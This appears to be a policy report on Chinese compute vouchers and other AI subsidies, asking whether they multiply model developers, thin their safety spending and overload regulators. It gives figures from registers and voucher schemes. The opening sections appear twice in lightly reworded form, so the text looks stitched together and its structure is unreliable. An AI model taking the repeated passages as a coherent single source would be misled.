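# Subsidized proliferation of AI model developers and its consequences for safety oversight

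## How subsidies for many developers could weaken safety

Governments in several parts of the world subsidize organizations that build artificial intelligence (AI) models. In China, much of the money comes from cities and provinces that want AI firms of their own. In other industries, such as solar panels and electric vehicles, similar spending has coincided with many new entrants, falling prices and heavy losses. A glut of AI developers could cause safety problems as well as economic ones, because unprofitable developers might spend little on making their models safe and regulators might have too many developers to watch.

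Training a model takes a great deal of computing power ("compute"), which small firms usually rent. Shenzhen, a technology hub in southern China, subsidizes this expense with vouchers. Under the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's application guide, *深圳市科技创新局2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025), an organization that spends at least 500,000 yuan a year on rented compute can take up to half off the price of its contract. A firm less than a year old can take off 60%. Each organization can save at most 10 million yuan a year (about $1.4 million), which is half the price of a 20-million-yuan contract. Only organizations that operate in Shenzhen qualify. The vouchers cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and the later stages that adjust its behavior.

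These terms include few safety requirements. If a project raises ethical or safety issues in fields such as medicine, biology or information, the applicant must follow existing national rules and submit any approvals they require. The bureau's checklist for applicants, *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点*, has seven points on matters such as legal status, the computing contract and double funding, but none on testing the model. Shenzhen's developers are still subject to China's AI regulations, but testing a model thoroughly does not earn them a larger voucher.

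### Who counts as a developer

A model developer is an organization that trains or substantially retrains a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of tasks. The worry applies more to some developers than to others.

Frontier developers are those whose models are among the most capable in the world. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on risks that arise at this frontier, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. A careless frontier developer could therefore do the most damage. But a city voucher will not create a frontier developer, because the typical voucher can support a small specialized model but falls far short of the cost of training a large general-purpose one, according to *From Vouchers to Visas*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's study of China's local incentives.

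The worry applies more to smaller developers that train their own models, since half their computing bill can be a large part of their budget. The danger they pose depends on what a cheaply trained model can do.

Some firms retrain open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Such a firm starts from capabilities that somebody else paid for. Retraining can also weaken the original safeguards, and the original developer can't see what happens on another firm's machines. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, an account of competition among Chinese AI firms, counts hundreds of thousands of derivatives of open-weight models. Most are probably harmless. Still, the point about small vouchers is somewhat weaker here, because a sum that would barely start a frontier training run may pay for a good deal of retraining.

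An application provider, such as a travel agency with a booking chatbot, builds a product on someone else's model. Its mistakes can hurt customers, but it is not a model developer, and the company that supplies the model can test the model and often cut off access. Public statistics tend to count application providers and model developers together. Shenzhen's action plan, as the Chinese technology site Laoyaoba reported in March 2025, aimed for more than 3,000 "AI companies" by 2026, without separating the few that train models from the many that use them. Under the city's 2024 voucher guide, also from the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau, the city paid up to half the bill for firms that only bought model services.

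### Forms of subsidy, and who competes to pay them

The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) lists the subsidies the city offers. They include compute vouchers, model vouchers for firms that use another company's model, vouchers for training data, research grants, support for the first use of new AI software, bonuses for skilled staff, and investment from national, city and district funds.

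These forms of subsidy affect developers differently. A compute voucher lowers only the developer's computing bill. A state investment fund buys a share of the firm and can keep it running through years of losses. Shenzhen announced a 10-billion-yuan fund of this kind for AI and robotics in February 2025, according to the State Council of China. Public purchasing gives a developer revenue, and in principle the buyer can write safety requirements into the contract. In a speech translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, President Xi Jinping named government procurement as one of the tools for supporting AI. Cheap electricity saves the data center money first, and a developer gains only if the data center then lowers its rental prices.

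A subsidy also may not stay with the firm that receives it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a payment to firms that adapt and deploy another company's AI model. The supplier can respond by changing its license fee and how adaptable it makes the model, which may cancel out part of the benefit to those firms. Part of the value of a voucher for small application providers could therefore go to a large developer.

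Who pays the subsidies also matters. A subsidy race is a competition among governments, often cities or provinces, to attract or create firms in the same industry with public money. Yicai Global's *China’s Major Cities Intensify Tech Rivalry With Free Office Incentives* describes one in which Guangzhou and Shanghai add financing and housing to the free offices that start-ups could already get elsewhere. Lin reports that Anhui province gives regional competition as the reason for its AI investments. Smaller cities also take part. The Quanzhou Municipal Government, for example, offers up to 2 million yuan for research projects in areas that include general-purpose models.

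Compare the European Union's AI Factories, which give access to supercomputers under one common initiative. An authority in charge of a single program can decide whether to fund five developers or fifty, and can demand safety tests of all of them. A city in a race has less freedom. If it adds a costly condition, the start-up may move to the next city, and while the jobs and taxes are local, most of the harm from an unsafe model would fall elsewhere. (A badly designed national program could of course scatter its money just as widely.)

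China has a mixture of the two. Local governments issue the vouchers, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute traces the idea to guidance from the National Development and Reform Commission, the national planning agency. Rules from the Jiangxi Development and Reform Commission, in force since August 2026, set up a provincial voucher and encourage localities to write their own voucher policies. In July 2025, Xi questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). A planning official promised the following month to avoid "disorderly competition", Fortune (2025) reported, and the national planning agency said it would keep issuing vouchers, according to the South China Morning Post. The warnings are good evidence that officials see duplication, but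 not of how many extra model developers resulted.

### The four links

Put as an argument, the worry has four links, and any of them could be false:

1. Subsidies create model developers that would not otherwise exist.
2. Each developer then has thinner resources than it would have in a less crowded field.
3. Developers with thin resources do less safety work, that is, they spend less on testing, safeguards, security, monitoring and incident response.
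4. A larger number of developers reduces the safety oversight of each.

Safety oversight means checks on developers by public authorities or outside evaluators: registration, testing, inspection, audit and penalties. Caseload is the number of developers or models an oversight body is responsible for, relative to the size of its staff.

Subsidies for many developers could weaken safety in two ways. A regulator could have more developers than it can oversee, even if all of them are well funded. Developers that are short of money could also cut back on safety work, even under an excellent regulator. Both effects depend on new developers entering the field, so if subsidies add few of them, neither effect would be large.

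Shenzhen's target shows that officials may pursue the number of firms for its own sake, but plenty of firms would have entered the market without subsidies. Osawa's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes new developers that were already big names in other parts of the technology industry, China's rough equivalents of Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. In Global Times' *China's NDRC rebuts subsidy claims by international institution* (2026), the planning agency rejects subsidies as the explanation for Chinese industrial strength in general. The agency is not neutral, but it is right that a subsidy and a new firm in the same city do not prove that one caused the other.

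Although a subsidy gives a firm more money, subsidizing many developers could leave each with fewer resources than it would have in a smaller field. One reason is fragmentation, the division of an industry's engineers, customers and compute among many firms. Another is that competition can push down prices. In *China’s Economic Involution*, Chen describes a cycle in which the central government sets growth targets, local officials subsidize favored industries to meet them, more firms enter, and profits fall. The Chinese word for the outcome is *neijuan*, usually translated as "involution", which means competition so intense that firms cut prices and margins without lasting gain. It often accompanies overcapacity, a lasting ability to produce more than buyers will take at a price that covers costs. Chen notes that nobody can measure involution exactly, so observers rely on signs such as the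 share of firms losing money, profit margins, and the proportion of productive capacity in use.

Only some of these signs apply to AI. A car maker with too much capacity has idle factories and unsold cars, but a developer can copy a finished model at almost no cost, so it has no unsold stock. Losses, idle data centers and falling prices are better indicators. Lin reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024 and that its large rivals followed within days. Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*, found the price war still deepening two years later. Caixin Global (2026) likens the flood of similar models in niches such as tourism and finance to the earlier booms and busts in solar panels and electric vehicles. But ByteDance and Alibaba are rich companies fighting for customers, so they could have had this price war without any vouchers.

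A shortage of money would reduce safety work in particular because much of that work is a fixed cost. Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, costs about the same whether the model has a thousand users or ten million, and a small developer has less revenue to cover it. Competition may add to the pressure. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarizes a 2016 model of an AI race in which rival teams skimp on safety to win. However, an anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, argues that all developers have reason to underinvest in safety because they keep the profits while society bears most of the harm. If that is the main cause, making developers richer would not solve the problem.

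*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that because few firms build frontier systems, the state can use the law to follow their work without massively increasing its capacity. Adding many developers would shrink that advantage, at least if the newcomers need the same scrutiny. But subsidies can also help regulators. Shenzhen's subsidy applicants must submit audited accounts, their computing contract, and a description of what the compute is for, and they must consent to an audit of its use. This is more than most governments know about a small developer. And firms can spend model vouchers only on models registered with China's internet regulator, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, so unregistered developers lose customers.

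### Rival claims

Some critics of this concern accept that subsidies bring in weak developers but expect them to disappear soon. Chen counts 400 Chinese electric vehicle makers that have stopped operating since 2018, leaving about 100. Lin sees the start of a similar shakeout (a wave of failures, mergers and withdrawals) in AI, where the 2024 price cuts reduced the number of mid-tier developers. Regulators might therefore be overloaded for only a few years. However, local governments also keep favored firms in business, as Chen describes for electric vehicles, and copies of an open-weight model can keep circulating after its developer has closed and nobody is left to fix faults.

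Others argue that small developers pose little danger because the most serious risks come from frontier models. This seems to me the strongest objection for today's small models trained from scratch.

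## How subsidies for many developers could weaken safety

Governments in several parts of the world pay organizations to build artificial intelligence (AI) models, the systems behind products such as chatbots and coding assistants. In China, much of the money comes from cities and provinces that want their own AI firms. In other industries, such as solar panels and electric vehicles, similar subsidies have coincided with many new companies entering the market, falling prices and heavy losses. A glut of AI developers could create safety problems as well as economic ones, because unprofitable developers might spend little on making their models safe and regulators might have too many developers to watch.

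Shenzhen, a technology hub in southern China, subsidizes the computing power ("compute") used to train models. Training takes a great deal of compute, which small firms usually rent. Under the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025), an application guide for compute vouchers, an organization that spends at least 500,000 yuan a year on rented compute can get up to half off its contract. A firm less than a year old can get 60% off. The cap is 10 million yuan a year (about $1.4 million), so the city would pay half of a 20-million-yuan contract. Only organizations that operate in Shenzhen qualify. The voucher covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and the later stages that adjust its behavior.

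These terms include few safety requirements. Applicants whose projects raise ethical or safety issues in fields such as medicine, biology or information must follow existing national rules and submit any approvals those rules require. The bureau's application checklist, *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点*, has seven points on matters such as legal status, the computing contract and double funding, but none concerns model testing. Shenzhen's developers are still subject to China's AI regulations, but testing a model thoroughly does not increase the size of a developer's voucher.

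### Who counts as a developer

A model developer is an organization that trains or substantially retrains a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of tasks). The worry that subsidies could weaken safety applies more to some developers than to others.

Frontier developers are those whose models are among the most capable in the world. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on risks that arise at this frontier, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. A careless frontier developer could therefore do the most damage, but a city voucher is very unlikely to create one. According to *From Vouchers to Visas*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's study of China's local incentives, vouchers can typically support a small specialized model but cover far less than the cost of training a large general-purpose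 one.

The worry applies more to smaller developers that train their own models, since half of their computing bill can be a large part of their budget. The danger they pose depends on what a cheaply trained model can do.

Some firms retrain open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. These firms start from capabilities that somebody else paid for. Retraining can weaken the original safeguards, and the original developer cannot see what happens on another firm's machines. In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, an account of competition among Chinese AI firms, Lin (2026) puts the number of derivatives of open-weight models in the hundreds of thousands. Most are probably harmless. Still, the point about small vouchers is weaker for firms that retrain existing models, because a sum that would barely start a frontier training run may pay for a lot of retraining.

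An application provider, such as a travel agency with a booking chatbot, builds a product on someone else's model and is not itself a model developer. Its mistakes can hurt customers, but the company that supplies the model can test the model and often cut off access. Public statistics tend to count application providers together with model developers. Shenzhen's action plan, as the Chinese technology site Laoyaoba reported in March 2025, aimed for more than 3,000 "AI companies" by 2026, a category much wider than model developers. The 2024 voucher guide from the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau offered to cover up to half the bill for firms that only bought model services.

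### Forms of subsidy, and who competes to pay them

The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) lists several kinds of AI subsidy. Besides compute vouchers, the city offers model vouchers for firms that use another company's model, vouchers for training data, research grants, support for the first use of new AI software, bonuses for skilled staff, and investment from national, city and district funds.

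These forms of subsidy affect developers differently. A compute voucher lowers only the developer's computing bill. A state investment fund can put capital into a firm and keep it operating through years of losses. Shenzhen announced a 10-billion-yuan fund for AI and robotics in February 2025, according to the State Council of China. Public purchasing gives a developer revenue, and in principle the buyer can write safety requirements into the contract. President Xi Jinping named government procurement among the tools for supporting AI, according to a translation of his remarks by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Cheap power lowers the data center's costs first, and a developer gains only if the data center then lowers its rent.

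A subsidy also doesn't necessarily stay with the firm that receives it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a payment to firms that adapt and deploy someone else's model. The model's supplier can respond by changing its license fee and how adaptable it makes the model, which may cancel out part of the benefit. Part of the value of a voucher for small application providers could therefore go to a large developer.

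A subsidy race is a competition among governments, often cities or provinces, to attract or create firms in the same industry with public money. Yicai Global's *China's Major Cities Intensify Tech Rivalry With Free Office Incentives* describes one in which Guangzhou and Shanghai joined a trend of offering start-ups free offices and added financing and housing. Lin reports that Anhui province gives regional competition as the reason for its AI investments. Smaller places take part too. The Quanzhou Municipal Government, for example, offers up to 2 million yuan for research projects in areas that include general-purpose models.

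Compare the European Union's AI Factories, which give access to supercomputers under one common initiative. An authority in charge of a single program can decide whether to fund five developers or fifty, and can demand safety tests of all of them. A city in a race has less freedom. If it adds a costly condition, the start-up may move to the next city, and while the jobs and taxes are local, most of the harm from an unsafe model would fall elsewhere. (A badly designed national program could of course scatter its money just as widely.)

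China has a mixture of the two. Local governments issue the vouchers, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute traces their spread to guidance from the National Development and Reform Commission, the national planning agency. The Jiangxi Development and Reform Commission's rules, in force since August 2026, govern a provincial voucher and encourage localities to write their own voucher policies. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Xi asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. The following month, a planning official promised to avoid "disorderly competition" (Fortune, 2025), and the agency said it would keep issuing vouchers (South China Morning Post). The warnings are good evidence that officials see duplication, but they do not show how many extra model developers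 resulted.

### The four links

Put as an argument, the worry has four links, and any of them could be false:

1. Subsidies create model developers that would not otherwise exist.
2. Each developer then has thinner resources than it would have in a less crowded field.
3. Developers with thin resources do less safety work, that is, they spend less on testing, safeguards, security, monitoring and incident response.
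4. A larger number of developers reduces the safety oversight of each.

Safety oversight means checks on developers by public authorities or outside evaluators: registration, testing, inspection, audit and penalties. Caseload is the number of developers or models an oversight body is responsible for, relative to the size of its staff.

Subsidies could weaken safety in two separate ways. A regulator could have too many developers to oversee, even if all of them were well funded, and developers short of money could cut back on safety work even under an excellent regulator. Both depend on new developers entering the market, so if subsidies add few of them, neither would weaken safety much.

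Shenzhen's target shows that officials may pursue the number of firms for its own sake, but some developers would have entered the market without subsidies. Osawa's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes newcomers that were already big names in other parts of the technology industry, China's rough equivalents of Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. China's planning agency also rejects subsidies as the explanation for Chinese industrial strength in general, in Global Times' *China’s NDRC rebuts subsidy claims by international institution* (2026). The agency is not neutral, but a subsidy and a new firm in the same city do not prove that one caused the other.

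Subsidizing many developers could leave each one with fewer resources than it would have in a smaller field, even though a subsidy gives a firm more money. The industry's engineers, customers and compute could be fragmented among many firms, and competition could drive down prices. Chen, in *China's Economic Involution*, describes a cycle in which the central government sets growth targets, local officials subsidize favored industries to meet them, more firms enter, and profits fall. The result is called *neijuan*, usually translated as "involution", which means competition so intense that firms cut prices and margins without lasting gain. It often accompanies overcapacity, a lasting ability to produce more than buyers will take at a price that covers costs. Chen notes that involution is hard to measure exactly, so observers rely on signs such as the share of firms losing money, profit margins,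 and the proportion of productive capacity in use.

Only some of these signs carry over to AI. A car maker with too much capacity has idle factories and unsold cars, but a developer can copy a finished model at almost no cost, so unsold stock doesn't pile up. Losses, idle data centers and falling prices are better indicators. Lin reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024 and that its large rivals followed within days. Jiang (2026) found in *AI for less* that the price war was still deepening two years later. But ByteDance and Alibaba are rich companies competing for customers, and they might well have had this price war without vouchers.

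A shortage of money could reduce safety work in particular because much of that work is a fixed cost. A "red team", which attacks a model to find its weaknesses, costs about the same whether the model has a thousand users or ten million, and a small developer has less revenue to spread that cost over. Competition may add to the pressure. In a 2016 model of an AI race, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarizes, rival teams skimp on safety. But an anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, argues that all developers have reason to underinvest in safety, because they keep the profits while society bears the harm. If that is the main cause, giving developers more money would not solve the problem.

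*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that because a small number of firms build frontier systems, the law can follow their work without a massive increase in the state's capacity. That advantage shrinks as the number of developers grows, at least if the newcomers need the same scrutiny. But subsidies can also help a regulator. Subsidy applicants in Shenzhen must submit audited accounts, their computing contract and an account of what the compute is for, and must consent to an audit, which gives the government a lot of information about small developers. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, firms can spend model vouchers only on models registered with China's internet regulator, so a developer that skips registration forgoes subsidized customers.

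### Rival claims

Many of the weak developers that subsidies bring in could soon disappear in a shakeout, a wave of failures, mergers and withdrawals, so a regulator's overload might last only a few years. Chen counts 400 Chinese electric vehicle makers that have stopped operating since 2018, with about 100 left. Lin sees something similar in AI, where price cuts in 2024 reduced the number of mid-tier developers. But local governments also keep favored firms alive, as Chen describes for electric vehicles, and copies of an open-weight model can keep circulating after its developer is gone and nobody is left to fix faults.

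Small developers may also pose little danger if the gravest risks arise at the frontier. This argument is currently hard to rebut for small models trained from scratch, but it may not stay true. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) considers a developer with a fixed training budget of $1,000 and suggests that the biggest spenders' lead could eventually shrink. Until then, regulators would have a "governance window" in which they can aim their rules at a few large organizations.

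Competition can also reward safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing application providers. Accidents raise a provider's costs, so a provider with a safer system can sell more and take business from its rivals. Each provider therefore invests more in safety than would maximize the industry's joint profit. The developer may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates return only part of the benefit. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

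Finally, dominance by a few developers has its own dangers. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that hospitals, banks and other critical services could fail together if they all relied on the same flawed model, and that concentration gives a few companies great power over the technology. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that people need a real chance to change providers or have a decision reviewed. More developers could help with these problems, though how much is less clear. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Usage of frontier models scores about 1,150, roughly what nine equal firms would produce and well under the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated.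 Subsidizing another model developer would not reduce concentration in advanced chip packaging, which scores 8,100, or in the machines that print the most advanced chips, which score 10,000.

### What could test each link

Model registers and subsidy budgets can show how many developers there are and who funded them. To learn whether subsidies caused developers to enter the market, researchers need a comparison, for instance between similar cities that did and did not offer them. Company accounts and prices can help show whether developers' resources are stretched thin. Researchers can study the effect on safety work through formal models, whose results follow from their assumptions; experiments in which people play simplified races; statistical studies of older industries; and ratings of AI developers' safety practices. The ratings are the most directly relevant, but a rich developer may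 score well because it is older or more in the public eye rather than because of its wealth. To assess the effect on oversight, researchers can examine regulators' staffing and caseloads in AI and in industries such as coal mining.

None of this evidence covers the whole causal chain. It comes from different populations, and findings about solar manufacturers or players in an experiment may not hold for a start-up in Shenzhen. Uncertainty also grows with each link. If each link independently had a 70% chance of being true, the three-link route through thin resources would hold about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34) and the two-link route through oversight about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The final outcome is also hard to observe. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on how well current safety practices work in the real world, so even firm proof that subsidized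 developers do less safety work would not show how much harm follows.

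## How many AI developers public money has produced

Nobody has counted the AI developers that exist because of public money, and available records can only narrow the range of possible totals. In China, the terms of local subsidies show what kind of developer they could fund, and a national register shows how fast the number of AI services has grown. Neither shows which firms would have entered the market without public money.

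### Who gets a voucher

Shenzhen's compute vouchers are among the most generous, but many other places now have their own. Qingpu, a district on the western edge of Shanghai, offers them to any organization that rents AI compute for research from an unrelated supplier. The district's social media account, Green Qingpu, urged firms to find their September computing bills and apply in *来不及解释了，快上车* (2026). Jiangxi, a poorer inland province, accepts companies, universities and research institutes, according to Shao's *最高150万元！江西第二批算力券开始兑现* (2026). Beijing's first "compute innovation vouchers" go only to small technology firms and start-up teams, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *北京首次发放“算力创新券”* (2026). The southern city of Zhuhai proposed terms much like Shenzhen's in draft rules published in March 2025 (Zhuhai city government, 2025).

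| Place | Share of compute bill | Yearly maximum (yuan) | Bill that earns the maximum (yuan) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 50% (60% for firms under a year old) | 10 million | 20 million (16.7 million) | Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau |
| Zhuhai (draft) | 50% (60% with a filed AI service or algorithm) | 10 million | 20 million (16.7 million) | Zhuhai city government |
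| Qingpu, Shanghai | 30% | 15 million | 50 million | Green Qingpu |
| Jiangxi | 20% | 1 million | 5 million | Shao |
| Beijing | 25% | 200,000 (500,000 in recognized incubators) | 800,000 (2 million) | Beijing Youth Daily |

All five schemes require the developer to cover a good part of the cost itself. A Shenzhen firm must usually spend 10 million yuan of its own to receive the full 10 million, and a Jiangxi firm must spend 5 million to get 1 million back. Qingpu and Jiangxi also reimburse firms only after they show proof of spending. Vouchers like these help firms that already have investors or customers much more than they help new founders with no money.

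Budgets also limit the number of developers that subsidies can support. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* lists compute voucher budgets of 600 million yuan in Shanghai, 100 million in Chengdu and 30 million in Shandong, with some Shanghai firms able to recover up to 80% of their rental fees. At 10 million yuan per developer, these budgets could support 60 developers in Shanghai, ten in Chengdu and three in Shandong. Smaller vouchers would reach many more firms but help each one less. In February 2025, Shenzhen announced a larger package worth 4.5 billion yuan ($630 million) (Chen Yu, 2025, *Shenzhen unveils $630 million subsidy plan to boost AI, robotics sector*). It has to cover robotics as well as AI, and model and data vouchers as well as compute.

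Vouchers for rented compute also bring customers to data centers, so creating developers may not be the vouchers' main purpose. Tom's Hardware reports that some Chinese data centers run at only 20% to 30% of capacity after a building boom.

Vouchers can also relocate developers without creating new ones. Zhangjiang AI Innovation Town, in eastern Shanghai, accepts only companies whose registration, operations and tax affairs are inside an area bounded by three roads and a river. A company that moves its registration away before the money arrives gets nothing, under the Zhangjiang Science City administration's *关于2026年第2季度张江AI创新小镇“算力券”“模型券”“语料券”专项政策受理工作的通知* (2026). An existing developer that moved into the area to qualify would raise the number of developers in Zhangjiang but not in China.

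Vouchers continued to spread after the central government warned against duplication and disorderly competition in the summer of 2025. Beijing's compute innovation vouchers and Jiangxi's provincial ones both date from 2026. In September 2026 Hubei promised to raise the share its vouchers cover and extend them to purchases of AI services, according to Yicai's *湖北：发放“算力券”提升补贴比例，将模型、词元等服务模式纳入补贴范围* (2026). Jiangsu followed with vouchers for training data, models and tokens, the small units of text by which suppliers charge for model use. Even one-person companies can get the token vouchers, according to Xu's *三张补贴券为AI研发“精准加油”* (2026).

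Much of this newer money goes to firms that use AI, so it should create more application providers than model developers. But the change is only partial, since Shanghai's August 2026 plan for private investment still promised compute subsidies for companies that train large models, as Yicai reported in *上海：依法依规开展算力补贴，推广发放“算力券”“模型券”“语料券”* (2026).

### What a voucher can buy

A voucher of 2 million yuan, or about $280,000, is more than the $140,000 to $200,000 that the Foreign Policy Research Institute gives as typical, but well below the maximum of about $1.1 million in Zhejiang, the home province of the AI developer DeepSeek. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) estimates that training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs around $200 million. On that estimate, the $280,000 voucher would cover 0.14% of the cost and Zhejiang's maximum would cover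 0.55%.

The $200 million figure is doubtful, however. Its cited source, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), gives no such price for a single model. It reports that Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, spent $216 million and $141 million respectively on compute for all their research and development over a year. The final training runs, which produced the released models, took only about 12% of Z.ai's spending and 23% of MiniMax's, or roughly $27 million and $32 million, and each sum covers a year's worth of models. The rest went to things like experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

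So $200 million looks more like a year's research spending than the cost of one model. The $280,000 voucher would cover 1% of Z.ai's $27 million, and Zhejiang's maximum would cover about 4%. These shares are still small, and they may overstate what the vouchers would cover now, because the spending dates from 2024 and 2025 and models have grown since. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion parameters. Moonshot has not disclosed how many chips it used or for how long, according to Tencent Technology's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, so outsiders cannot estimate the model's cost with confidence.

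A firm that starts from an existing model can spend far less on training. DeepSeek spent $294,000 on training its reasoning model R1, as Kotasthane and colleagues note, and MiniMax spent about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model, according to Qian in *China's AI Landscape*. Both figures cover only a late stage of training, after the company already had a base model. DeepSeek put the final run for R1's base model at about $5.6 million. But a start-up can now download a capable base model for free, and the maximum Shenzhen voucher of about $1.4 million would exceed what either company spent on that late stage.

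A newcomer would need more than $300,000 to become another DeepSeek, because the price of a successful run leaves out skilled researchers and failed experiments. Still, vouchers are large enough to help a firm become a developer by retraining someone else's model, though too small to help it train a frontier model from scratch.

One local subsidy is large enough to complicate this account. Qian reports that Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan (about $7.1 million) for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens. That is over a quarter of what Z.ai spent on a year of final training runs. The threshold is also low, since leading developers train on trillions of tokens. A subsidy this large could plausibly lead a team to build a general-purpose model, at least if it was already close to doing so.

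### What the register counts

Companies in China must file generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, before offering them to the public. The regulator had 64 services on file at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later. The total was 748 at the end of 2025 and 796 at the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). It rose to 988 by the end of June, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and to 1,112 by the end of August, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest count, for October 31, is 1,245, from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

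Growth has accelerated from about 20 new services a month in 2024 to 37 in 2025 and 50 in the first ten months of 2026. These services come from a smaller number of developers. Three developers account for 15 of the models in the records that Qian analyzed. Inspur, a partly state-owned technology group, has seven, and the telecom companies China Telecom and China Mobile have five and three.

Some filers also do little development of their own. The regulator's local offices keep a separate list of applications that directly call a model already on file, so the main count leaves out many application providers. That list nearly doubled, from 481 entries in February to 955 in October, while filed services grew by 56%. But a filed service can still be a light adaptation of an open-weight model, and the totals don't separate these from models trained from scratch.

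The totals miss other developers because companies don't have to file models that they use only internally or sell only abroad. Qian also found that the records generally list a family of models once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share an entry. A developer could release ten increasingly capable versions in the same family without adding to the count.

The regulator's count also apparently includes services that have shut down, so it can keep rising even if many developers fail. The total was 1,112 in August, and the 133 services added since then brought it to exactly 1,245. Likewise, the 124 services added in July and August account for the whole increase from 988 to 1,112.

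Qian examined more than 6,000 records up to November 2025, including a separate register of algorithms, and found that private companies dominated both model development and deployment. State-owned companies, universities and government bodies played a secondary role and mostly built specialized tools, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineering. Private companies can still receive public money, since vouchers are as easy for a private start-up to use as for a state laboratory.

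The models' locations more strongly suggest that subsidies have an effect. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang have over 80% of the models, and their cities and districts also tend to have the most to spend on subsidies. According to Qian, dozens of cities in these places pay 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its maximum from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025. But the same five places also have much of China's technical talent and private wealth, so they would probably lead even without subsidies.

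A reward for filing can also change the statistics without creating a developer. A company might file a product it would otherwise have kept in-house, or register in whichever district pays best. Qian suspects some entries are "merely geographic arbitrage."

The timing of filings points to another cause. New models surged about six months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and new deployments surged after about three months. Approval usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three for a deployment, so the timing roughly fits a rush to respond to R1. Subsidies may have helped companies respond, but a rival's success set off the rush, since vouchers had already been available in some cities for a year or more.

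### Private money, price cuts and the shakeout

Companies and investors spend far more on AI than the voucher schemes do. Shanghai's entire voucher budget of 600 million yuan (about $84 million) is well below what MiniMax alone spent on research computing in a year. Investors cover the losses at MiniMax and Z.ai, which both had expenses two to three times their revenue and said they did not expect to make a profit in the foreseeable future, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*.

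Some of those investors are governments. The 10-billion-yuan fund that Shenzhen announced for AI and robotics is a thousand times the city's maximum voucher, so a single investment from it could matter much more to a large developer than a voucher would. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that the state also influences investment through capital controls, which keep household savings in state-owned banks and make capital artificially cheap. They say this leads to overinvestment of the kind seen in solar panels and electric vehicles. This may be true, but cheap capital is available to many industries, so it does not by itself explain why so much went into AI models.

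Other newcomers are backed by large, wealthy companies. Meituan, best known for delivering food, released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that it matched models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released in February, and that Meituan says it trained the system entirely on Chinese-made chips. Meituan is a clear case of a near-frontier developer that local compute subsidies did not create, since a company of its size hardly needs a 10-million-yuan voucher to enter the market.

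The price war that ByteDance's 99% cut helped to spread in 2024 has affected rich and poor developers differently. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that with hundreds of well-funded competitors, prices fall toward zero and giving models away becomes the normal way to survive. Alibaba can profit from a free model because developers who build on it often rent Alibaba's cloud computing, which is partly why its cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to September 2025. Start-ups that sell only models don't have this second source of revenue, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that they struggle to make money from open models.

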